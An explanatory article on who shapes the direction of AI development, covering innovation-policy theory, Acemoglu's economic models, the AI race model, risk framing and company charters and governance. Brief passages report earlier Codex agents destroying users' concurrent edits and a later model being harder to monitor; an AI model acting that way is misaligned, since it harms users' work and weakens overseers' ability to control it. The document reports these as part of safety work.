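# Who Sets the Goals and Direction of AI Development

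## What it means to set the direction of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do mental work, such as translating a contract, reading an X-ray or writing a program. Its best-known products are general-purpose models, which handle many kinds of tasks without being designed separately for each. The most capable of these models, and those close to them, are called frontier models.

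The direction of AI means which kinds of AI people build, for whom, how fast, and whether they build some kinds at all. This is separate from how safely a developer builds a given system, because a product's safety doesn't determine whether people want it or support its purpose.

No single body controls the direction of AI. Companies, investors, researchers, regulators, governments, ethics committees and the public each influence part of it, and each has its own view of what could go wrong. People disagree about whether anyone considers the direction as a whole. Companies publish visions of the future they are building, governments publish national strategies, and some people think no one should direct AI's development.

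### The system, the organisation and the technology

People discussing "the goals of AI" often mix up what engineers train one system to do, what an organisation hopes to achieve by building it, and where the technology as a whole is heading. The differences are visible in a single product, GPT-5.3-Codex, a software-writing agent that the American company OpenAI released in February 2026. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file system, with little supervision. OpenAI has since released more capable models, but it documented this one in unusual detail.

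OpenAI's earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across edits the user had made in the meantime. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety work on the agent, describes the remedy. During reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, engineers paired the agent with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the agent when it left those edits in place. Preserving a user's edits is a goal for one system. Much of the research field called alignment deals with goals at this level, and asks whether a system has taken on the aims its makers intended.

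OpenAI's aim was much wider. Its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), describes a move from an agent that writes and reviews code to one that can do "nearly anything developers and professionals can do on a computer". The published scores fit that aim. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of general computer use on which people score about 72 percent, the agent scored 64.7 percent, up from its predecessor's 38.2 percent. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, it gained less than half a point, though it improved markedly on a test of terminal skills.

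Setting the direction of the technology means deciding what the industry as a whole should build, including whether agents that do office work are a good use of scarce computing power and engineering talent compared with the alternatives. OpenAI could train its agent perfectly and meet every commercial target without settling that question, because its rivals, customers and investors also influence the answer.

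The idea that a technology has a direction, and that people could choose another, comes from the study of innovation policy. In *Which way?*, Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre (2018) criticize governments for treating innovation as a race along one track, in which a country can only move ahead or fall behind. They describe it as a branching process, in which some paths get money and attention and others get very little. For example, military and security work is the largest single area of public investment in science and technology worldwide. Checking whether each weapon is safe to handle would not show whether that allocation is a good one.

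In their view, public debate narrows to "how much?", "how fast?" and "what risk?", and neglects "which way?", "who says?" and "why?". Similarly, Jasanoff, in *Technologies of Humility*, proposes four questions about any enterprise that aims to change society: what is its purpose, who will be hurt, who benefits, and how can anyone know? Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, call for reflection on the purposes of science as well as its products. Setting the direction of AI means deciding what to build, for whom, how fast, and whether to build it at all.

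The only real difference between the lists concerns speed. Stirling and his two co-authors count "how fast?" among the narrow questions, because once everyone has accepted a single direction, only speed is left to argue about. If the direction is still open, speed becomes a substantive choice. For example, a society might want medical AI sooner and autonomous weapons later, or never. Stirling and his co-authors want deliberation over speed and direction together.

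### The four questions put to a software agent

OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex fairly thoroughly before release. Its staff measured how often the model produced forbidden content in conversation, though they noted that such tests are of little use for judging the real risks of a coding tool. They also checked whether it preserved a user's changes, gave it questions on laboratory work that could be relevant to biological weapons, and had it attack deliberately vulnerable software and simulated networks. The model met all the company's thresholds in the cybersecurity tests, so OpenAI added safeguards and treated it as highly capable in that field, without being certain that it was.

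None of these tests helps decide what to build. OpenAI had made that decision earlier, when it expanded Codex from programming to professional work in general. The launch announcement reports the decision without comparing it with any alternative. OpenAI released the agent to people with paid ChatGPT plans.

The agent itself affects the pace of AI development. OpenAI called it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Staff used early versions to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results, and many of OpenAI's researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months before. The system card addresses this subject only by finding that the agent falls short of the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement, a danger threshold. It does not discuss whether AI development should speed up in this way, or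 whether anyone should build such agents at all.

It is too much to expect a safety test to settle the direction of AI, just as a crash test can't settle how many cars a city should have. Test results can still affect a small part of that direction, namely who can use a system and for what. In response to its security findings, OpenAI set up a programme that gave defenders trusted access to its agent's cyber capabilities, and it rerouted some suspicious requests to an older model. But these measures restricted the use of a product whose purpose, market and timing the company had already chosen.

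The pattern held seven months later for a far stronger model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra covers cyberattacks, attempts to trick the model past its safeguards, its alignment, destructive actions and the company's ability to monitor its reasoning. It reports unwelcome findings, including that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Every item concerns how the model behaves or how well people can control it. Stirling (2014) described the same habit in the regulation of other technologies, where risk assessors ask whether particular direct risks are tolerable, often too late for significant change, and the choice of direction goes unexamined.

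### Who holds which lever

Several kinds of actor can push the direction one way or another, and each has its own means of doing so.

| Actor | Lever | Where it has most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that develop AI | Computing power, hiring, release | All four questions |
| Investors | Capital | What to build, how fast |
| Research communities | Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), peer review | What to build |
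| Regulators | Law | Whether at all, for whom |
| Governments as funders and buyers | Grants, investment funds, contracts | What to build, for whom |
| Ethics bodies | Advice, sometimes a veto | Whether at all, where they have a veto |
| The public | Votes, purchases, protest | Any of the four, mostly indirectly |

Companies appear to hold the strongest position. According to Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6 percent. Universities produced one on their own, five came from collaborations between industry and academia, and two came from other organisations. OpenAI produced the most, with 19 models, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba with 11.

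The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, using criteria such as technical advance, historical significance and citations, and Stanford HAI warns that the result is not a census. A small model that a hospital builds for its own patients would probably not appear. The count therefore measures who leads in the kind of AI that the field already considers important, and deciding what is important is partly a judgement about direction. Much AI development falls outside the count. The software-sharing site GitHub, for example, hosts 5.6 million open-source AI projects.

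How a developer releases a model also helps set the direction of AI. For 45 of the 95 models, the developers offered access only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. The developer can then change the terms later. It can also decide who gets which version, as Anthropic did in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two forms of one model. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, blocks certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards.

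Still, companies depend on others for the means to build AI. Chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip. Capital matters as much as chips. According to Quartz's summary of the same Stanford survey, private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese government fills part of that gap as an investor. Its guidance funds have provided an estimated $184 billion since 2000, though this multi-year total is not directly comparable with the private figures.

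The public's influence is harder to measure. Buying decisions give people little of it. As Daly (2026) points out in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, people can have great freedom to choose among the options on a screen and very little influence over which options appear there. (Daly runs a project in decentralised digital infrastructure, and so has an interest in one of the proposed remedies.) Protest can do more. Marchers in central London called for better AI safety on November 21, 2026, and an older case shows what a campaign can achieve. In 1998 a small American seed company patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, which would have stopped farmers from replanting what they harvested. When rumours spread that the agricultural company Monsanto would buy the firm, a campaign group, Rural Advancement Foundation International, organised worldwide opposition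 and, as Jasanoff recounts, forced Monsanto to back down. The campaigners had answered the question of whether to use the technology at all while it was still years from the market, before any regulator considered its safety.

Someone can have real authority in one institution and still feel that they have little influence over the overall course of AI. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires to study twelve senior decision makers in universities, government, business and civil society in North America and Europe. Most felt able to bring about change inside their own organisations, but few dealt regularly with interest groups outside them. One, the scientific director of a research institute, worried that "we collectively race forward" without knowing how to control AI smarter than people. Twelve responses can illustrate this experience,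 but they can't show how common it is across the field.

### Framing of risk

How an actor uses its lever depends on what it regards as a danger. *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the standard definition of framing, by the communication scholar Robert Entman. A writer or speaker frames a matter by picking out some parts of it and giving them more prominence than the rest, which promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement and a remedy. An actor's framing of risk is therefore the set of harms it treats as its concern, together with the causes and remedies it assumes.

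Framing a problem means selecting what to consider, so every framing omits something, even when the people who chose it are honest. Jasanoff gives the example of chemical safety, where toxicologists spent decades refining tests that assumed people are exposed to one chemical at a time. In ordinary life people are exposed to many at once, and testing single substances more precisely will not reveal what the mixture does. New evidence does not always broaden the framing either. After a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a gas that killed thousands, the industry improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk, but it developed no new method for assessing what happens when a company moves a technology into a very different industrial culture. Well-defined, short-term risks get attention partly because experts know how to measure them.

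Large companies' public statements about AI show a similar pattern. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Of the hundred largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged none. Discrimination, privacy, fraud, cyberattacks and weapons, and the devaluation of human creativity made up over half of all mentions. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination and 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the danger that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

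Almost no company mentioned the concentration of power in the hands of those who control advanced AI, or the race to deploy it at the expense of safety. A panel of 272 experts in a companion study had placed both among the most severe risks. These two omissions matter most here because both risks arise from the direction of AI development, and no test of a single product would find them. However, a company may manage a risk that it never mentions in public, and the sample leaves out several developers of the most capable models because they were not listed on a stock market.

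Framing also changes with the audience. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of the annual reports that US-listed companies must file with the financial regulator, quotes Meta, the owner of Facebook, warning that AI might fail to improve its products or its profitability. The IT services firm Cognizant mentioned bias, but as one of several things that are costly to test for and could hurt its margins. Investors read these filings to learn about risks to their money, so companies describe harm to other people in them mainly as a cost to the firm.

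### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic and political theory can explain how a technology might take a direction that nobody chose, but showing that AI did so requires records of what people decided. Company charters and ownership papers identify who has the formal power to change a developer's purpose. Safety frameworks, in which companies name dangerous capabilities and say what they will do when a model reaches them, show directly how a developer frames risk. Laws and national strategies do the same for governments. Budgets help check whether a government's spending matches its rhetoric, since it may regulate one kind of AI while funding another.

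Stated aims can differ from what people reward. Studies of research papers and benchmarks examine what is rewarded by counting which achievements authors claim and which scores they compete for. These studies cover only published work, and the leading companies now publish less of it. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the code used to train them. Case histories of ethics bodies can show what happened when advice conflicted with a commercial plan. But the cases outsiders know about are probably those that ended in a public quarrel, so they are a poor guide to how often such bodies succeed quietly.

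Surveys can show which direction researchers and the public would prefer for AI, but those preferences have no effect unless people have a way to act on them. Trials in which members of the public help write rules for AI go further because they test whether ordinary people can do the work and whether a developer acts on the result. The history of earlier technologies can show where deliberate attempts to steer them succeeded or failed, but the same conditions may not hold for AI.

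The claim that nobody considers the direction as a whole is hard to prove because it is a negative claim. A single actor that had asked all four questions and used its lever according to the answers would refute it.

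## Economic and political theory: why a technology can take a direction nobody chose

An industry can settle what to build, for whom and how fast without anyone in it asking those questions. Economists and political theorists explain this in several ways, and in most of their explanations every participant behaves sensibly. Research firms work on whatever pays best, laboratories try not to lose to their rivals, and their combined decisions determine the technology's direction.

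### How profit picks between technologies

The main economic explanation is directed technical change, a theory of why innovators improve some kinds of technology and neglect others. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the standard version, describes an economy in which skilled and unskilled workers use different kinds of machine. Research firms can invent machines for either group, and they work on the kind whose patents they expect to be more profitable.

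Two things affect that estimate. Goods that scarce workers make tend to sell at higher prices, so a machine that helps to make them earns more per user. This is the price effect, and it draws inventors towards whichever group is scarce. The market-size effect draws them the other way, because a machine for the larger group has more potential users. In lecture slides for MIT students, Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, combines the two in one ratio:

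Vₛ / Vᵤ = (pₛ / pᵤ)^(1/β) × (S / U)

Here Vₛ and Vᵤ are the values of a new machine used by skilled and by unskilled workers, measured as the profits its patent would bring in over time. pₛ and pᵤ are the prices of the goods each group makes, and S and U are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers. β is the share of revenue that goes to workers, and the rest goes to the machine suppliers.

Prices depend in turn on how much each group produces. If buyers give the two kinds of goods equal weight, working out the prices turns the ratio into:

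Vₛ / Vᵤ = (Nₛ / Nᵤ)^(−1/σ) × (S / U)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Nₛ and Nᵤ are the numbers of existing machine types for skilled and unskilled workers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the economy can use one group in place of the other. At σ = 2, when the relative wage of skilled workers rises by 1 percent, employers cut their relative use of skilled workers by 2 percent.

Suppose there are four skilled workers for every unskilled one, equal numbers of existing machines for each group, a σ of 2 and a β of one half. The abundance of skilled workers lowers the relative price of their goods to about 0.71. Raising that to the power 1/β, or squaring it, gives 0.5. The price effect therefore halves the relative reward for inventing machines for skilled workers, and the market-size effect multiplies it by four, so the reward is twice as large as for unskilled workers' machines. The result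 reverses if employers find it hard to substitute one group for the other. With σ at two thirds, the same fourfold abundance makes a machine for skilled workers worth half as much as one for unskilled workers.

Acemoglu uses the model to explain why many inventions of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced skilled artisans when unskilled labour was becoming plentiful, and why technology later favoured educated workers as their numbers grew. He also cites Hanlon's (2014) study of the British cotton industry. When the American Civil War interrupted the supply of American cotton to British mills, inventors filed a flurry of patents for spinning Indian cotton, which was harder to prepare but still relatively abundant.

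### When an early lead grows

In the basic version of Acemoglu's model, a technology can't win by starting first, although some technologies seem to. An early lead corrects itself because the more machines skilled workers have, the more they produce, the cheaper their goods become, and the less another such machine earns.

Acemoglu then allows for past research making further research of the same kind easier. He measures this effect with δ, which is 0 when past work helps both fields equally and 1 when it helps only its own field. A lead in one field then makes new inventions there easier to produce but less profitable, and the lead grows only if σ is larger than 1/δ.

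Suppose one field has four times as many inventions as the other, σ is 2 and everything else is equal. Each new invention in the leading field is then worth half as much as one in the other field. If δ is 1, an hour of research in the leading field produces four times as many inventions, so it earns twice as much and researchers all move there. If δ is 0.25, the hour produces only about 1.4 times as many inventions, so it earns less than an hour in the field that is behind.

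Energy is Acemoglu's example of a lead that grows. Better solar panels do little for coal mining, and customers can use either source for most purposes, so δ and σ are both high. Fossil fuels started far ahead, so without government action, firms in the model keep improving them indefinitely, even though an economy that ran on renewables was also possible and would have polluted much less. He recommends immediately introducing a carbon tax and a subsidy for clean research, because every year of delay widens the gap.

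That outcome is bad because the people who burn fossil fuels don't pay for the damage. Lock-in alone wouldn't make it bad, since an industry can also lock itself into the better technology. Anyone who wants to use the model to argue against the current direction of AI therefore has to show both that an early lead is helping the leading technology get further ahead and that this technology causes harm that its makers and buyers ignore.

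With AI, the choice is between software that takes over existing tasks and software that gives people new ones. In a related model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the two can stay in balance, but the economy can also drift to a point where machines do all or most of the work. The outcome depends on quantities that economists know poorly. Most estimates of σ for skilled and unskilled workers lie between 1.4 and 2, so a lead would grow only if δ exceeded a threshold between 0.5 and 0.71, and Acemoglu concedes that δ is hard to measure. Comparable estimates for two kinds of AI would be even harder to get.

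### What counts as good for workers

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) argues that AI is heading too far towards automation. It calls a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and it sorts technologies into five types.

| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
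|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same |
| Automation | A robot that installs cable | Down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling | A device that lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for incumbents | Up or down |
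| New-task-creating | Fibre-optic networks, which need specialist installers | Up | Up |

They start from the premise that expertise raises pay only when a job requires it and few people have it. American air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards around $40,000, largely because almost any able-bodied adult can learn the crossing guard's job in one to three days. A better tool lets electricians do more work, but the price of that work may then fall, so their pay could rise or fall. Automation also raises output, but the skill it replaces loses its value. A technology that creates new tasks requires expertise that hardly anyone has yet, so the three economists consider only this type unambiguously good for workers.

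The economists illustrate the difference with imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earned a median of $79,000 in 2024. One tool guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through each repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training. Another helps mechanics learn to service spacecraft, where they have almost no competition because the occupation barely exists. The economists admit that the spacecraft case is unusual, and that in a few years today's trainees will be incumbents with something to lose.

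Over the long run, new tasks have been a major source of work. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But labour's share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. Much of the new work since 1980 has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs, and many of the clerks and factory workers whom machines replaced lacked the education for those jobs.

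Employers also settle part of the direction of AI through how they use a tool after its developer has finished work on it. A start-up and a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities developed an AI assistant that talks cleaners through their tasks and checks the results. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss some of its delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that there is little technical difference between the two tools, but count only the assistant as potentially pro-worker, because its designers meant it to support workers' autonomy. They can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the assistant for surveillance too.

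### Why firms might build too little of it

The economists argue that the market undersupplies tools that make workers more productive, even though such tools should benefit employers too. One reason they give is workers' bargaining power. Workers with rare knowledge of a profitable product can negotiate higher pay than they would earn elsewhere, and managers may automate mainly to end that advantage. Suppose a firm's output is worth 100, of which 40 goes to its workers and 60 to its owners. If automation lowers the value of the output to 95 and the workers' pay to 25, the owners receive 70. They gain 10 even though the firm produces less.

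Developers build what employers will buy. The large AI firms already know how to make and sell automation software, and start-ups often design products that those firms would want to buy or carry on their platforms. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideology that they say dominates the AI field and treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as its highest goal. AGI is a contested term, which they take to mean machines that exceed all human capabilities. A firm that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to invest in tools for human experts. In a later post, quoted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), Acemoglu called the focus on AGI "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work".

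In February 2026, the three economists doubted that AGI was near. They argued in part that AI makes too many mistakes to replace most experts but can still be very useful to them, just as a stethoscope can help a doctor without being infallible. This argument weakens as models become more reliable. The argument about incentives gets stronger, if anything, because managers who want to replace well-paid staff have better software to do it with.

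Governments also push firms towards automation through tax. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent, and equipment and software at about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. Suppose that a worker can do a task for $100 before tax and a machine can do it for $110. If tax adds 30 percent to the cost of the worker and 5 percent to that of the machine, the employer pays $130 for the worker or $115.50 for the machine, and so chooses the machine even though it uses more resources. The estimates are several years old and Congress has changed the tax code since, but the example shows how legislators can affect the direction of AI through general tax rules that don't mention AI.

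Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson make nine proposals for American policy:

1. Use public spending on health care and education to encourage tools that support staff.
2. Hire AI experts into government.
3. Fund research into how people and AI can work well together.
4. Award public money through prize competitions instead of fixed specifications.
5. Tax the hiring and training of workers at the same marginal rate as equipment and software.
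6. Enforce competition law against dominant technology firms.
7. Give workers a say in how AI is developed and used.
8. Give people more legal control over the use of their expertise to train AI.
9. Loosen occupational licensing, so that a nurse with good tools can do some of a doctor's work.

In *WTF is pro worker AI*, the economist Gans objects to both the definition and the list. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a capability widely will tend to reduce its value. Education does the same. Universal schooling ended the premium people once earned for being able to read and write, but nobody calls it bad for workers. Gans also sees no clear connection between most of the nine policies and a market failure.

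Gans has a strong point about the definition. Acemoglu and colleagues say that a technology can fail their test and still be desirable, which makes the test a poor guide to which AI a society should want. The complaint about the policies is only partly fair. Equal taxation addresses a measured distortion, and competition law addresses the worry about start-ups that cater to a few large buyers. The case for licensing reform and for more government experts rests on other grounds.

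*Building pro-worker AI*, by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, says that individual firms aren't responsible for making a future full of AI work well for workers, though everyone has an interest in that outcome. If this is right, asking companies to think harder about the direction of AI would achieve little while taxes and customers reward them for something else.

### Racing with less caution than anyone wants

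The economic models leave out rivalry between developers who fear losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

In a hypothetical race, two teams, A and B, have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Each picks a level of caution between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its caution. The team with the higher score finishes first, and its level of caution is the probability that its AI is safe. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0.4 to the loser, while a disaster is worth 0 to both. Each team therefore most wants to win safely, but would much prefer a safe win by its rival to a disaster.

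If both choose full caution, A wins safely, which is worth 1 to A and 0.4 to B. But B can raise its expected payoff to 0.69 by lowering its caution to 0.69, which puts it just ahead of A. A then lowers its own caution to regain the lead, B lowers its caution again, and this continues until A's caution is down to 0.5. To overtake A at that point, B would have to go below 0.2, and winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting A win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to B, so B stops. A's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.5 and B's from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster has risen from zero to one half. Both would have preferred full caution, but neither could rely on the other to keep to it.

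In this two-team case, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by what each team loses when its rival wins safely, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.3 divided by 0.6, or 0.5. If A's lead were 0.6, its caution would be 1, and if its lead were 0.1, its caution would be about 0.17. Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams and greater hostility can both raise the danger. Information can raise it too, because teams that know how close the race is have more reason to skimp on safety.

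The model is deliberately simple, with a single winner and no customers, courts or regulators who might punish recklessness, so its numbers can't serve as a forecast. It also takes the goal of the race as given, so the teams decide how fast to go and how careful to be, but not whether to build something else. It still shows why a developer might sincerely want the whole industry to slow down, yet speed up its own work.

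### Knowing too little, then acting too late

Governments can step in when markets and races go wrong, but David Collingridge explained why this is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He gave the example of a British royal commission that, in the early days of the motor car, thought the most serious problem would be dust from untarred roads.

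Collingridge thought some control was still possible. Since forecasts will often be wrong, he wanted decision makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and corrected cheaply. By that standard, a large data centre financed over decades is a worse choice than a small one, whatever either is used for.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) applies a similar idea to AI. Investors pay for computing infrastructure, the infrastructure determines which capabilities developers can build, and expectations of higher productivity attract more investment. Other organisations then arrange their work around the resulting technology and find it hard to abandon. Whoever controls the money and infrastructure can influence the direction of innovation without taking part in decisions about any particular product. Herrera offers this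 as a way of organising existing research and doesn't test it against data. It is one account of what researchers call structural risk, which is harm that comes from the way AI changes incentives and power rather than from any single faulty system.

Andy Stirling, an innovation scholar who objects to treating innovation as a race along one track, argues that better forecasts would not remove the difficulty. In *Keep It Complex* (2010), he looked at dozens of published studies that compared the costs of ways of generating electricity. Many gave precise answers, but the results varied so widely between studies that someone could pick assumptions to support almost any ranking. They varied partly because the researchers chose to count different things, and more measurement cannot settle whether a risk to future generations should count for more than a high bill today.

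Stirling concludes that choosing a direction is a political act, even when officials present it as a technical finding. He wants experts to tell decision makers how the answer changes under different assumptions, and he wants societies to keep several quite different options alive. Some evidence suggests that politics makes a difference. *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, by Gans, reports the two economists' point that businesses choose different technologies in countries where institutions give workers more power, and still compete successfully abroad. Gans dislikes the pro-worker proposals but finds this a compelling argument against the idea that one path is inevitable.

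### Whether anyone should steer

In July 2026 a group of economists published a short statement, "We Must Act Now", calling on their profession, policymakers and technology leaders to help "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". The organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and the total approached 2,000 within days. Axios points out that the organisers got such broad agreement by keeping the text vague.

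John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied that policymakers would have to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and said that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His objection is in effect the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, and it has a long history in economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that no planner can gather it. Competing firms can try many directions at once and drop those that fail, whereas a planner who picks one may never find out what the others would have produced.

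Automation has also made people richer. Machines made cloth cheap, and more recently they have let people with diabetes measure their own blood glucose without a trained technician. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this. They also report that the American Medical Association has for decades resisted letting nurse practitioners do more. Any attempt to steer technology carries a similar risk, because people with a comfortable position can use public rules to keep it. A policy of favouring workers could end up favouring those who lobby most effectively.

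The steam engine, however, supports Cochrane's argument less well than he suggests. British handloom weavers lost about two thirds of their earnings in the early nineteenth century. Wages eventually recovered, helped by new work in railways, factories and offices, but this did little for the weavers. The argument from competition also depends on firms trying different things, but rivals who all pursue AGI are trying different ways to reach the same goal. In the race model, each new rival can also make the others less careful.

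Theory can't settle this dispute. The models show that a market can produce a bad outcome even if everyone in it is rational and well informed, but not that the market for AI has done so. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and that their evidence of a tilt towards automation is anecdotal. In the version for the Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, they write that market failures lead to systematic underinvestment in pro-worker AI. In the abstract of the working-paper version of *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they write more cautiously that the failures "may lead to underinvestment", which is the claim their evidence supports.

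Cochrane's warning is strongest against proposals to favor particular technologies that hardly anyone understands yet, and weakest against changing the tax code. Legislators already steer technology when they tax workers several times as heavily as machines, and equal rates would leave employers freer to choose between the two.

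## Company charters and ownership: what developers say they are building and who can change it

In the race model, every team already knows what it is racing to build. Real companies have to state that goal, which they do in charters, share documents and letters from their chief executives. These texts are partly advertising, but anyone can compare the old and new versions when a company revises its goal, and ownership papers show who could revise it again.

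### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they are for

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its 2018 Charter gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition makes the labour market the measure of success. A system that replaces an accountant brings OpenAI closer to its goal, while a tool that makes the accountant better at the job may not. Unpaid work, such as caring for a parent at home, hardly counts. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI more loosely as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", so the company has two definitions that an AI might meet at different times.

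The Charter also makes the unusual promise that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. In the race model, a team that valued a rival's safe win as much as its own would have no reason to become less cautious. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

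In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), sets out five newer commitments: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He doesn't repeat the promise to stop and help a rival, and instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* compares the two texts and finds that the emphasis has moved from safety and long-term risk towards economic and social questions. Altman writes that the principles may change again, and promises to be open about when and why.

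Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its certificate of incorporation, quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That legal purpose was the same three years later, when the company prepared to sell shares to the public. When announcing a new trustee, however, Anthropic described its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI". This wording assumes that advanced AI will arrive and concerns how the world gets through it, whereas the legal purpose commits the company to building it.

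### Goals that founders can rewrite

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, says its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Its co-founder Demis Hassabis earlier used the slogan of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including surveillance that violates international norms and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people.

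On February 4, 2025, Google published a new version without the list. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. Google now promises to weigh a project's benefits against its foreseeable risks.

The 2018 list was a rare case of a leading developer ruling out a whole class of AI. It was company policy, not part of Google's charter, so management could drop it without asking shareholders. A shareholder vote might not have saved it, because Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind's founders had sought stronger protection. They obtained a promise against military use when they sold the laboratory to Google in 2014, and later spent years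 negotiating for a legally independent structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021.

Control is more concentrated at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. In January 2024 he said that Meta would build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly", meaning that others could download and modify it. In a July 2025 letter, he said the goal was to "bring personal superintelligence to everyone" and that Meta would be careful about what it released openly. Within eighteen months he had changed what Meta was building and raised doubts about who would be able to control it, and no other shareholder could have outvoted him.

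Elon Musk's xAI announced in July 2023 that its goal was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Musk set it up as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, but journalists did not report the change until August 2025. In February 2026 Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, the rocket company he controls.

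### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders tried to prevent this kind of personal control. From 2019 a nonprofit board governed the commercial company, and investors had no seats on it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that the nonprofit could override for-profit interests, and that the company had capped shareholders' returns to remove the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited profit.

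The board used its main power on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. After four days Altman was back in charge, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

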